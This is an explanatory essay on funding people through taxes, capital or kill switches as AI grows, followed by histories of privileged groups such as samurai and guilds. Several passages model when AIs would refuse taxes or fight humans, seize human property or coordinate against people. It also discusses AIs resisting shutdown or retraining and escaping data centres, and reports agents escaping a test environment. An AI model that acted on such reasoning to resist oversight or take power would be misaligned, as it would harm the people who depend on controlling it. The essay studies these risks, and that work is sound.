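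Much more money went into the congressional elections of November 2026, mostly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. A rival network, Public First, wants stricter oversight. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Public First's advocacy group raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, which barred the group from spending that half on elections.

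Counts of the spending differ. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports at least $54 million for Leading the Future and, by Public First's own figures, more than $63 million for Public First. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker that put the total for all AI super PACs at $79 million.

The money bought less than these sums suggest. Of the 48 candidates that Leading the Future backed, 41 won, but many of them held safe seats. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. They spent $21.3 million on one candidate in a New York primary, Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law. He lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big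 Tech a foil* that groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost even though Trump had won the state by 18 points. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

These results support Trammell and Patel's confidence in voters, at least on a subject that voters care about. They are weaker evidence about the future, because most voters in 2026 still had jobs, and AI companies still needed them as customers and needed their permission to build. Capture also works best on rules that get little public attention. Voters who would punish a senator over a data centre near their homes may never hear that he changed the definition of "AI services" in a tax law.

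The stakes so far have also been small. The two networks' $117 million is about one sixty-thousandth of the $7 trillion in shares that Senator Sanders' bill would transfer to the public. If such a bill came close to passing, the owners could spend a thousand times as much as in 2026, and that would still be less than 2% of what the bill would take. The two networks also spent much of their money against each other, but a tax on both sides' donors would give them a reason to cooperate.

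### Turning taxes on people who own land

A government that relied on AI companies might also shift taxes onto whatever people still owned. Drago and Laine expect land and energy to keep their value when human work does not, so these would be obvious targets. An AI company could sincerely argue for replacing a tax on its machines with a tax on land, on the usual grounds that land is fixed in supply and cannot move abroad.

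Suppose a country collects $700 billion a year from AI-owned capital and $300 billion from land, which earns $1 trillion a year in rent and belongs mostly to people. Competition from tax havens then forces it to halve the tax on capital. To keep payments to citizens unchanged, it must raise the land tax from 30% to 65% of the rent. A notary who rents out a field for $40,000 a year now keeps $14,000 instead of $28,000. Landowners like him are funding a larger share of the payments than before, while the AI companies' share has shrunk.

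Taxes could force people to sell their land to AI companies without any change in the law. Suppose a pensioner pays a 1% yearly tax on a plot worth $200,000. If AI companies want land for solar panels and bid its price up tenfold, her bill rises from $2,000 to $20,000. Her plot is worth more, but she may have to sell it to pay the tax, and the most likely buyer is one of the companies. Exempting an ordinary plot for each person would protect her, but only while a majority of legislators wanted to keep the exemption.

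### From charity to off switches

Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals for sharing AI wealth by how much control each gives people over the capital itself. The table adds who has to keep cooperating for each proposal to work and what could go wrong.

| Arrangement | What people have | Who must keep cooperating | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Nothing they can claim | The owners of the machines | Owners agree to stop giving |
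| Universal basic income | A payment and a vote | Legislators, tax collectors | Repeal, or capital moves abroad |
| Public fund | A vote over a state that owns shares | The government, companies, courts | The government spends or diverts the fund |
| Universal basic capital | Shares in their own names | Companies, courts | Seizure, dilution, or owners sell |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Shares and a device that controls equipment | Whoever installs the devices | Someone disables them or builds machines without them |

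Charity from robot owners could in principle last forever. The owners might want one another's continued cooperation and offer their own only to those who donate to everyone else each year. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this, since the owners could renegotiate at any time.

People keep a basic income only as long as their votes can protect it. With a public fund, the state also votes as a shareholder and collects dividends wherever the company moves, which partly solves the problem of tax competition. People who own shares individually don't need the government as an intermediary. Trammell and Ho add that a democratic fund that voted its large holdings aggressively could influence companies more than millions of scattered shareholders would. Small shareholders might do better with a right to veto certain changes in company policy.

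People who received cash could buy shares or something more tangible, such as a family farm, but Trammell and Ho give reasons why a government might hand out capital instead. Many people would save too little, because they are used to living on wages and trusting the state. One person's holdings may also protect others, because widely spread wealth makes it harder for a few owners of autonomous drones to dominate everyone. They compare this with the American Founders' argument that widespread gun ownership protects neighbours as well as owners.

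With kill switches, each citizen would own some equipment outright and hold a device that could direct it, shut it down or destroy it. Trammell and Ho admit the idea may sound cartoonish. It is meant to replace the strike. If each of 300 million people controlled an equal part of a country's power stations and factories, one person switching off their share would have little effect. If a tenth of them did so together, output would fall by a tenth or more. People would still have to organise, as strikers do, and would lose income while the machines were off.

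The switches would also need protection from blackmailers and from AI. Infobae reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. New machines would need switches too. In an economy that grows by 15% a year, the capital stock doubles about every five years, so switches fitted once to all existing machines would cover about half of the stock after five years and a quarter after ten. To keep control, people would need a law requiring a switch in every new machine, and a state willing to enforce it.

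Timing therefore matters for every arrangement in the table. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass AI taxes while they still have an incentive to. Davidson thinks people can respond to gradual disempowerment as it appears, because by then they will understand it better and have AI to help them. But waiting is less reasonable here than for other problems, because gradual disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to act. Passing a tax early also offers limited protection, since a later government could repeal it more easily than it could confiscate shares held in people's own names.

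## Whether AI systems would go on paying

Kill switches and shares in people's own names mainly protect people from a government that no longer needs them, but the AIs being taxed could become a bigger problem. The harvesting tax is designed for an AI that cannot hide, lobby or refuse. Autonomous AIs that held most of the wealth might also run the data centres, the police drones and the tax office. If they could refuse to pay, people's income from the tax would depend on the AIs having a reason to keep paying it.

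Few people today pay taxes out of affection for those who receive the money. Patel notes that Americans with six-figure incomes give roughly a fifth of their pay to old people they have never met, because paying is easier than breaking the law or emigrating. He expects AIs to support people in much the same way, though he thinks they might defect if the rate were 99% or if the law barred them from working. This comparison omits the taxpayer's power to resist. A surgeon who stops paying cannot defeat the police, and neither could a single AI if the state and the other AIs combined against it. But the police might lose if all the AIs stopped paying at once.

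### A condition for paying

The following condition is only an illustration. Let the AIs together hold wealth *V*. If they pay a tax that takes a fraction *τ*, they keep (1 − *τ*)*V*. If they fight, they have a chance *p* of winning and keeping everything, they lose everything otherwise, and the conflict costs them *C* either way. They can therefore expect *pV* − *C* from fighting, and paying is at least as good as long as

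*τ* ≤ 1 − *p* + *C*/*V*.

If a conflict with humans would cost AI systems a tenth of their wealth, they would give up as much as 90% of that wealth to avoid it when their chance of winning is 20%, but only 15% when it is 95%. The tax they would accept therefore falls as they grow stronger, unless conflict stays expensive or they have no wish to resist.

In this condition, *τ* is the total fraction that the AIs give up. Even a 5% yearly tax leaves an owner who reinvests everything with 92% less after fifty years than it would otherwise have had. The table converts each ceiling into the equivalent yearly rate over fifty years. The last column applies the earlier rule that a yearly tax can support a human share of wealth equal to the rate divided by the growth gap, if people invest what they receive.

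| AIs' chance of winning | Most they would give up in total | Equivalent yearly tax over 50 years | Human share it supports at a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 4.5% | 45% |
| 50% | 60% | 1.8% | 18% |
| 80% | 30% | 0.7% | 7% |
| 95% | 15% | 0.3% | 3% |

The further ahead an AI plans, the lower the tax rate it will accept. If it plans five hundred years ahead, the rate in the last row falls to 0.03%. An AI that cared only about the distant future would eventually find any fixed yearly rate too high, unless its chance of winning was no greater than *C*/*V*.

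Even so, a very low tax rate could keep everybody comfortable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects it would, if people can stay in control and enforce the tax. Once the capital in the harvesting example had grown a hundredfold, a 0.3% tax would raise about six times what people received at the start. Getting strong AIs to fund a good living for people is therefore much easier than getting them to keep the human share constant.

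The condition leaves out what AIs could take from people. If people owned as much as the AIs did and the winner of a fight took everything, AIs with an even chance of winning would pay a tax of at most 10%, instead of 60%. AIs with more than a 55% chance would gain by fighting even if the tax were zero. A large human share is hard to defend because it requires a higher tax and also gives AIs more to gain by taking it.

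The condition also assumes that AIs are indifferent to risk. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible might be, but the AI in Korinek and Lockwood's model is not. Its utility is the logarithm of its spending, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so it would pay any tax below 100% rather than accept any chance of losing everything. Nobody knows whether future AIs will be more like the first or the second.

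### What a conflict would cost

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein use an example to explain why the cost of fighting leaves room for a deal. They suppose that a war between humans and AIs would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than 40%. If the odds were 95 to 5 in the AIs' favour, the AIs could expect 76% and people 4%. A peaceful split could still leave people with anything from 4% to 24%, depending on how well they bargained.

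This works only if both sides know who would be likely to win a war. A legislature that underestimated the AIs' strength would set the tax too high and start a war by mistake. Wars often begin when the two sides disagree about who would win, which is partly why Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs a broad right to privacy.

People could also deliberately increase what AIs would lose by attacking. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. This would hurt AIs badly and people only modestly, since most ordinary computing runs on simpler hardware. They add that even an off switch that might fail would make an attack riskier. In the illustration, raising *C* from 10% to 50% of the AIs' wealth lifts the ceiling from 15% to 55% when the AIs have a 95% chance of winning.

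However, the threat has to grow with the AIs. If the damage stayed fixed while AI wealth grew by 15% a year, *C* would fall from half of that wealth to about an eighth within ten years. AIs could also build chip plants that the system didn't reach. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI strong enough to win while losing almost nothing would have no reason to hold back, and that legal rights would not change this.

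### Whether seizing human property would endanger AIs

Guive Assadi, who works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, argues in *The case for AI property rights* that people who rob others would lose more after the fighting than during it. Non-federal property in Alaska, for example, is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi argues that the main reason they don't is that everyone else would fear being next and would stop working and investing. He told Filan (2026), in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, that after the Bolsheviks seized land and factories, Russian industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%.

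Russia is a loose comparison, because the country was also fighting a civil war and the Bolsheviks left hardly any owner secure. AIs might take only from people and reassure one another that their own property was safe. In Filan's version of this objection, productive AIs could agree to take only from owners who produced nothing, and so feel safe themselves. Assadi answered that each generation of AIs can expect a better one to replace it, and will then live on its savings, just as people would.

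Some AIs might never become obsolete. Filan imagined an economy in which such AIs did 60% of the work, weaker AIs did 40% and people did none. Assadi thought that if the strong AIs robbed people, the weaker ones might go on strike or demand higher wages. But the strong AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them, something human conquerors cannot do with captured land. Assadi replied that computers are easier to wreck than land, so weak AIs could threaten to destroy their own. Neither persuaded the other, and Assadi agreed that it was unclear how well owners would protect valuable computers.

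A few AIs seizing resources might be enough to start a collapse. Filan worried that each AI might have a small chance, say 0.5%, of seizing something, and that once one did, others would have less reason to hold back. If 200 AIs each had that chance independently, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would do so. Assadi thought that AIs might police one another to protect the system, as he says the United States should have policed settlers who invaded Cherokee land.

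Assadi names three situations in which his argument would fail.

- **A single dominant AI.** It would have no other AIs to alarm and could do everything itself. This might happen if AI improved its own software faster and faster. Assadi puts the chance of such an explosion at 5% to 10%, because the supply of chips would stay fixed while it lasted and the AI would have to produce all its own data.
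- **AIs that coordinate far better than people.** They would not need property rights to avoid fighting each other. Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than people do, but not perfectly. They could hide their strength and break promises, and neural networks are too opaque for one AI to verify another's intentions by reading its code. They could jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce an agreement, but one party might hide a back door in it.
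- **A rule that protects only AIs.** They would respect each other's property and ignore everyone else's. Assadi doubts that AIs would divide the world this way if they had long been working in mixed companies with people. Denying them rights, he thinks, would make the division more likely, much as slavery has led to massacres of free people.

Critics think the AI-only rule is much more likely than Assadi does. *On Owning Galaxies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the rule to international law, which states uphold because war would be worse for them. AIs could make a similar agreement among themselves that excludes people. thezvi expects them to do so eventually if people still own a lot, and says that stronger groups have often robbed a rich but powerless group while respecting their own members' property.

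Even where Assadi's argument works, it protects what people own much better than it protects a tax. An AI that stops paying tax has not taken anyone's house or shares. The other AIs pay the same tax, so they would probably be more pleased than frightened by its refusal. thezvi describes a wealth tax as a mild way of disregarding private property, which gives AIs that care about secure property a reason to oppose it. The notary's field would then be safer than the teacher's payment. This is another reason to give people shares and land early instead of promising them payments from a tax.

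The argument is also consistent with people losing a lot. Assadi told Filan that AIs will control most property in the future almost regardless of what people do, because they will earn more and invest their earnings. He described Thomas Jefferson's policy towards American Indians as economically rational, though not as just. Under that policy, the tribes would take up modern farming, which he said needed perhaps a tenth of their land, and give up the rest in half-forced sales.

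Assadi also points out that conquerors rarely take everything. He says the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn the country into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead. The story supports his point that the weaker side can survive, but the Chinese were worth sparing because they produced something, and they were the ones who paid the tax. People living on taxes from AI would produce nothing and expect the stronger side to pay them.

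### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein rely more on trade than on AIs' fear for their own property. Under present law an AI is its owner's property. An owner will want to replace an AI whose goals differ from his, so such an AI expects to be switched off or retrained, and will resist. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would do better at peace. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000.

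Threats of punishment don't deter an AI that already expects deletion, because it has nothing left to lose. Tax collectors would face the same problem, since they depend on fines. Laws that bar AIs from owning property would prevent them from building up fortunes, but would also leave courts with nothing to take from an AI that broke the law by holding assets through others.

Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm. People and AIs could then make many small deals, such as trading computing time for a vaccine. If each deal is worth 3 points to each side, both have earned more than 5,000 after 1,667 deals, so trading is better for each than attacking. Peace is still not guaranteed, because each side will attack if it expects the other to. Granting rights while AIs are still weak would help show them that people mean to trade.

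This model is fragile if the players value later deals less than earlier ones. If each deal is worth 0.1% less to a player than the one before, an endless series of deals is worth only 3,000 points, while a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000. Salib and Goldstein say that such discounting would generally just mean more deals were needed, but that is true only for patient players.

A tax can have the same effect. Suppose an AI values each deal 0.05% less than the one before. Without a tax, trading forever is worth 6,000 points to it, so it keeps the peace. If a government takes a third of its gain from each deal, trading forever is worth only 4,000, and the AI does better by attacking first. The numbers are arbitrary, but they show how a heavy tax could end the peaceful trade that was meant to make AIs pay it.

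Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that governments could tax AIs so heavily that the AIs' rights became worthless. They find some reassurance in the treatment of foreign companies and immigrants, who often cannot vote. Few governments tax them at extortionate rates, because that would destroy the gains from trading with them. This is a good reason to expect moderate taxes on AI, but a weak reason to expect taxes that hold the human share constant, since those may have to restrain the growth of AI wealth deliberately.

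Their objection to a more modest set of AI rights, such as protection from deletion, also applies to taxes. Those rights make AIs better off only by making people worse off, so AIs would doubt that people would keep honouring them. A tax that supports people is the same kind of transfer in the opposite direction. AIs might agree to it while weak and stop paying once strong. People who foresaw this would have a reason to attack first, while they still could.

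Heavy taxes would give AIs more reason to refuse to pay, but they could also delay the day when an AI could refuse successfully. Salib and Goldstein say that AI rights become dangerous if an AI uses its new wealth to grow so strong that it no longer fears or needs people. They would forbid AIs to spend money on weapons or political influence, or to improve their own abilities without human oversight. A tax that slowed the growth of AI wealth would also make it take longer for an AI to become that strong.

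The bargain also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein state that AIs could buy up people's resources peacefully, but that after this only valuable human labour would keep the peace. They expect comparative advantage to keep that labour valuable for a long time, because a very capable AI loses a lot by doing minor chores itself. Restrepo argues that computing power will eventually replace human work even on essential tasks, which seriously challenges this hope. Salib and Goldstein also note that people might use more resources than their work was worth if AIs ran short of something people need to survive, such as energy. One of their remedies is an unusual protective rule that would bar AIs from getting better at certain tasks that people still do best. Its purpose would be to keep AIs dependent on human workers, and the wages would be a side effect.

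### Doubts that the law would bind

Many writers on AI risk think these calculations give human law too much weight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers on the subject, said one might as well write "I OWN YOU" on an index card and wave it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that the concept of property had ever been robust to such large changes. thezvi, who quotes both, adds that it is unclear how anyone would collect a tax on a galaxy.

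*On Owning Galaxies* argues that property always rests on somebody's power to defend it. It questions whether a chief executive who controlled a superhuman AI would leave if the board dismissed him. It adds that AIs might not need to break the law, because a far more capable AI could persuade people to sign their property away. This would take the AI almost no resources, so the losses it would suffer in a conflict would no longer deter it from taking people's property. A government could forbid such contracts, much as many legal systems let children cancel theirs, but it would have to admit that adults were no longer competent to trade with AIs.

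Assadi calls property law a focal point, an arrangement that everyone keeps to because everyone expects the others to, and doesn't claim that it binds anybody by itself. The crayon card is a good reply to someone who expects one superhuman AI to obey a court, but a weaker one to someone who expects thousands of rival AIs that rely on courts to deal with each other. So the disagreement is largely about how many AIs there will be and how suddenly they will overtake people. Assadi expects people and AIs to work together for a long time, and noted in January 2026 that the best models were not yet ready to replace even junior software developers. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so that period may be shorter than he assumed. He told Filan that he would put the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5% to 10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps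 twice that if they don't.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett accepts that the human share will fall and asks only that the change be peaceful, which for him rules out AIs stealing people's wealth or subverting the law until people have no rights left. His practical reasoning is close to Salib and Goldstein's. *Consider granting AIs freedom* predicts that AIs with goals of their own will seek autonomy, either by escaping their data centres or by persuading people to grant them legal rights. Barnett thinks that AIs with a lawful way to pursue their goals have less reason to use violence, provided that the restrictions on them are not too burdensome. By this reasoning, an onerous tax could give AIs more reason to use violence.

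His position fits the condition under which AIs would keep paying better than a demand for a constant share does. People who accept a shrinking share can cut the tax whenever the AIs grow strong enough to resist it. But every cut lets AI wealth grow faster, which will probably raise the AIs' chance of winning a conflict and force another cut. Unless conflict would be very damaging, the rate would keep falling towards zero, and people would live on whatever they owned.

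### AIs that want people to keep their share

So far the AIs have cared only about themselves. Suppose instead that they value a dollar in human hands at a fraction *a* of a dollar in their own. A tax then costs them less, and the ceiling rises to

(1 − *p* + *C*/*V*) / (1 − *a*).

If AIs had a 95% chance of winning a fight that would cost a tenth of the resources at stake, those that valued a human dollar at 50 cents would pay a tax of up to 30% rather than fight. At 85 cents, they would pay even a 100% tax. An AI that fully shared the aim of preserving humans' share would pay without enforcement, however powerful it was. The outcome would then depend on the AI's values, and tax law would do little more than set the amount.

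Whether an AI would go on paying therefore depends largely on what its developers align it with. An AI that served its owner faithfully would look for ways to avoid the tax if the owner wanted it to. An AI trained to obey the law, as some legal scholars propose, would pay any rate the legislature set, including zero if lobbyists got the tax repealed. An AI devoted to humanity's interests might ignore the law and redistribute wealth itself. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that there is no reason to expect such an AI to preserve the arbitrary distribution of wealth that existed when it took charge. It might give some people more than the law required and take property from others.

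In a comment under that post, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, noted that AI companies already train models to follow a written specification, which tells them to serve users and obey the law. If this worked for far more capable AIs, he argued, they would probably keep money and government going, because the people in charge have a stake in the present order and would have no time to replace it. Others replied that models still cheat on programming tasks, and that a document written for chatbots may not constrain a system that could take over. Alexander agreed that no existing form of alignment works reliably in every situation. He argued that if people survive, they will have found one that does, and that training models to follow a specification is as likely to be that one as any other.

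Reliable alignment would also weaken the case for bargaining. Assadi told Filan that companies could probably train today's models to hand over any wages they earned. Filan expected this to become harder once AIs could pursue goals for months and had more opportunity to deceive. He added that if companies could do it, people would hardly need AI property rights to protect them. Assadi agreed, if the method were guaranteed to work forever. He doubts that it can be, because people and AIs will keep copying and modifying AIs, and the values of later AIs will drift away from those of the first ones.

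Drift would also favour AIs that gave less away, because they could reinvest more. Even if AIs that had lost the wish to support people held only a small part of all wealth, that part would outgrow the rest, like the untaxed pocket described earlier. The other AIs could prevent this by forcing the selfish ones to pay, but people would then depend on a tax that only AIs could enforce.

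## How long protected groups have kept their privileges

No tax on AI has been in force long enough to show how long one might last, so the evidence has to come from human groups. Several have continued to live from taxes, rents or legal privileges after their original economic role shrank. Britain's landed aristocracy, Japan's samurai, China's Manchu bannermen and Europe's craft guilds eventually lost most of what they had. Public pensioners and the residents of Alaska, who receive a yearly payment from the state's oil fund, have kept their benefits so far.

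### Britain's landowners

In the early 1870s, about a century after industrialisation began, about 7,000 people owned four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. With their families, they made up roughly 0.1% of the population. They lived mainly on rents, and they and their relatives dominated Parliament. Thomas Piketty estimates that farmland fell from more than half of British wealth in 1700 to well under a tenth by 1910.

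Beren Millidge uses the aristocracy as his main historical example of owners who lost control of a growing economy. He argues that aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and political power but were minor players at best within 100 to 200 years. He adds that the countries where they kept control are mostly poor ones that other countries outcompeted. Among his reasons for the decline are that value leaked to newcomers and that some newcomers had more bargaining power. Many landowners could offer a site for a cotton mill, but few people knew how to run one, so the mill owners got good terms. With AI, the owners of computers and energy might instead set the terms, because skilled AIs are cheap to copy.

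The landowners' decline was slow at first. Until about 1880 more than half of the richest people in Britain were landowners, partly because many of them also owned coal mines, docks or the ground under growing cities. Then railways and steamships brought cheap American grain to Europe. The price of wheat in Britain more than halved between the early 1870s and 1894, and farm rents fell too. In 1894 Parliament introduced a new tax on large inheritances with a top rate of 8%, which it raised to 40% in 1919 and 80% in 1949. In 1911 it took away most of the House of Lords' power to block laws.

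Critics of the comparison with AI point out that many aristocratic families stayed rich while their class lost its dominance. The family of the dukes of Westminster owned the fields that became Mayfair and Belgravia, and is still one of the richest in Britain. Millidge accepts this, and thinks it is probably better to be a minor rich person today than a powerful lord several hundred years ago. But Britain's peers were luckier than most European nobles. There were only 322 of them in 1707, while the nobles of 18th-century Europe numbered perhaps three or four million, about 2% of the population. Revolutions in France, Russia and elsewhere took many of these nobles' estates, and few of their descendants live on rents today.

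The aristocracy's political decline was also less peaceful than Millidge's account suggests. In 1831 rioters burned part of Bristol after the Lords rejected a bill to widen the vote. The Lords let the bill through in 1832 only when the king agreed to create enough new peers to outvote them, and a similar threat settled the dispute of 1911. In Ireland tenants refused to pay rent, and the British government eventually lent them the money to buy out their landlords. Industrial growth strengthened the landowners' opponents, but it took threats to change the law. The aristocracy is therefore a poor example of a group losing power without being forced, and its history should not reassure people living alongside AIs, since AIs could make threats too.

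The strongest objection to comparing humans with landowners is that other humans ran the state that took the landowners' privileges away. A lord who lost his power over legislation kept his citizenship, his property rights and the protection of the police, and his children could become bankers. The comparison also fails if AIs serve people faithfully, because the equivalent would be an industrial revolution in which landowners held 70% of the capital and also had 70% of the factory managers and workers devoted to making them richer.

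### Japan's samurai

The samurai were Japan's hereditary warriors, and from the early 17th century most of them lived on a yearly stipend from their lord, usually in rice. They made up 5% or 6% of some thirty million people, according to Sakeda and Akita's *The Samurai Disestablished*. Japan had no major war between 1638 and the 1860s, so they had almost no fighting to do, and many worked as officials instead. The father of Abei Iwane, a samurai from northern Japan, had a hereditary stipend of 65 koku (a koku is about 180 litres of rice) and earned another 35 as a finance officer.

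In 1868 samurai from the southwest overthrew the shogun, Japan's military ruler, and set up a new government. It cut stipends in the defeated domains almost to subsistence, and Abei, who was from one of these domains, had a stipend of only 16 koku. After the government abolished the domains in 1871, the national treasury had to pay all the remaining stipends, according to the National Archives of Japan's *Sample of Government Certificate for the Stipend*. The wiki Samurai Archives puts the cost at as much as half of all state revenue.

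The government ended the stipends in steps. In December 1873 it offered to replace smaller stipends with six years' income, half in cash and half in bonds that paid 8% interest. It extended the offer to all stipend holders in 1874, and 94,656 people accepted within three years. In 1876 it made the exchange compulsory. The largest stipends became bonds worth 5 to 7.5 years' income at 5% interest, which paid between a quarter and three-eighths of the old yearly income. Smaller stipends became bonds worth up to 14 years' income at up to 7%, which at best paid nearly all of the old income. Samurai Archives puts the losses at 10% to 75%, which is consistent with these terms.

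Several groups of former samurai rebelled in the mid-1870s. The largest rebellion, in Satsuma in 1877, was also the most decisive, according to Samurai Archives' *Meiji period*, and the government's new conscript army defeated it. Inflation after the war reduced what the fixed interest could buy. An inspector who visited Ishikawa prefecture in 1882 found that few former samurai had succeeded in business, even with loans, and that many faced hunger and cold.

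The exchange resembles proposals to give people capital before their labour loses its value. It turned a claim that depended on the government's goodwill into property that each family owned. But a bond pays a fixed sum, so most samurai gained nothing as Japanese industry grew. They would have done better with shares in that industry, provided they had not sold them early.

### The Manchu bannermen

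The Manchus conquered China in 1644 and ruled it as the Qing dynasty. They organised their soldiers into units called the Eight Banners, whose members and descendants were to serve the state and receive stipends permanently (Shuang Chen, *State-Sponsored Inequality*). Edward Rhoads estimates in *Manchus and Han* that in the late Qing there were about six million banner people, slightly more than 1% of China's population, including about 300,000 soldiers. Banner people could be soldiers, officials or farmers, but the state barred them from trade and other occupations.

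The Qing state worried about the cost of the banners for most of the dynasty. According to Dai's *Qing Military Institutions and Their Effects on Government, Economy, and Society, 1640–1800* (2017), it pushed many of the Chinese members out of the system to save money, starting in the Kangxi emperor's reign (1662–1722). In the early 19th century, the state tried to replace stipends in Beijing with land in Manchuria, but it moved only 698 households in two decades. An edict of 1865 allowed banner people to leave and make their own living, but hardly any did. The number of soldiers stayed roughly fixed while the banner population grew, so by the end of the dynasty only about one banner person in twenty was a soldier.

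None of this ended the stipends, because the rulers were Manchus themselves. It took a revolution to end the payments. When the last emperor abdicated in February 1912, the new republic promised to keep paying the banner soldiers until it had solved their economic problems. In 1914 its president had the promise written into a constitutional document as "effective forever without change". Rhoads describes what happened next in a later chapter of *Manchus and Han*. In cities where the banner people had fought the revolution to the end, payments stopped at once. They lasted five months in Hangzhou and at most a year in Chengdu. In Beijing, where Manchus still made up a fifth to a quarter of the population and were hard to ignore, the government kept paying until late 1924. By then the payments came three times a year and were each worth little more than ten debased copper dollars.

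Most banner people had no other trade, because the law that guaranteed them an income had also kept them from learning one. In Guangzhou, by one rough estimate, 20% of the Manchus lived comfortably, 60% scraped by as peddlers and labourers, and 20% barely survived. In Beijing many pulled rickshaws. Those in Manchuria had long supplemented their stipends by farming, hunting and fishing, and they may have coped best. The need for another way to earn a living would alone justify Drago and Laine's advice to keep people useful for as long as possible, even if it only bought time.

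### Europe's craft guilds

Customers, rather than the treasury, funded the privileges of guild masters. A weavers' guild could get the courts to fine or shut down anyone else who wove cloth in its town. Ogilvie's *The Economics of Guilds* reports that craft guilds spread through European towns from about 1100 and that their masters were always a minority. Masters made up at most 5% of the inhabitants of Paris, Florence and Turin, and 12% to 13% in 16th-century London and Augsburg. Entry fees averaged more than a year's income, according to Ogilvie's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds*. The grocers of 16th-century Paris charged a journeyman, a trained worker without his own shop, about nine years' wages to join.

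The guilds shared these profits with rulers through gifts, loans and help in collecting taxes, and rulers enforced the monopolies in return. Ogilvie thinks this bargain explains the guilds' long survival better than any benefit to the public. To defend its privileges, one German weavers' guild spent as much on lobbying and outside disputes every year from 1598 to 1760 as a master earned in 115 days.

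The bargain broke down earliest in England and the Low Countries. Craftsmen moved to the countryside or to towns such as Birmingham and Manchester, where guilds had little or no power. Parliaments made it harder for rulers to sell privileges, and broader taxes and public borrowing reduced governments' need to sell them. Elsewhere guilds lasted much longer. France abolished its guilds in 1791, during the Revolution, and its armies imposed the reform on countries they conquered. Austria, Spain and many German states kept theirs until the 1860s or later.

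Ogilvie also argues that strong guilds slowed economic growth, since Britain and the Low Countries had the weakest guilds and grew fastest. De Vries (2019), reviewing her book *The European Guilds*, accepts her evidence that guilds sought profit at others' expense but finds her argument about growth unconvincing, because northwestern Europe differed from the rest of the continent in too many other ways. If he is right, the guilds are only weak evidence that a country with many protective rules must fall behind its rivals.

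### Alaska's dividend and public pensions

Alaska has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The first payment and the 2025 payment were both $1,000, but after inflation the 2025 payment was worth less than a third as much. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend, and in 2017 the state's supreme court upheld the veto. The dividend now competes with schools and other public services for money in every budget. More than 600,000 Alaskans receive it, including most of the state's voters, which probably explains why no legislature has abolished it.

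Public pensions have lasted more than a century. Germany passed the first national pension law in 1889, and its system survived two world wars, hyperinflation and several changes of regime. Britain began paying pensions in 1909. People over 65 now make up about a fifth of the population in many rich countries. Governments do cut pensions, and Greece did so repeatedly during its debt crisis after 2010. In the US, the Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no property right to Social Security benefits.

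The British case also shows that a payment can keep its buying power while shrinking as a share of average earnings. In 1980 the government linked the basic pension to prices instead of earnings. By the late 2000s the pension had fallen from about a quarter of average earnings to about a sixth, although it still bought as much as before. The link to earnings returned in a stronger form in 2011.

Pensioners have an advantage that the samurai and the guild masters lacked, because almost every taxpayer expects to become a pensioner. AIs taxed to support humans would have no prospect of becoming recipients themselves. Alaska's dividend has a different advantage, in that it comes from a fund the public already owns, so no taxpayers have to give up income each year to pay for it.

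### Why the privileges ended

| Group | Size | What it received | How long it lasted | What ended or weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British landowners | About 0.1% of the population, with families | Rents, political power | Wealth and power mostly until 1880–1911 | Industry, cheap grain, taxes, wider voting rights |
| Samurai | 5–6% | Stipends from lords, then the state | About 270 years | Cost, a new government that wanted a modern state |
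| Manchu bannermen | About 1% | Stipends, reserved posts | About 270 years, then up to 12 under the republic | Revolution, after long fiscal strain |
| Craft guild masters | At most 5% to 13% of townspeople in the cities studied | Monopoly profits | Several centuries, in places about 700 years | Rivals outside the guilds, reform, French conquest |
| Alaskans | Nearly all residents | Yearly dividend | Since 1982 | Still paid, but worth less |
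| Public pensioners | About a fifth in many rich countries | Monthly income | Since 1889 in Germany | Still paid, with cuts |

Fiscal strain ended the samurai stipends within five years of the treasury taking them over, but the Qing dynasty tolerated it for two centuries. Whether fiscal strain would threaten people living alongside AIs depends on what governments promise them. A fixed standard of living becomes easier to afford as the economy grows, but a constant share of output does not, and the amount opponents could save by ending it grows every year.

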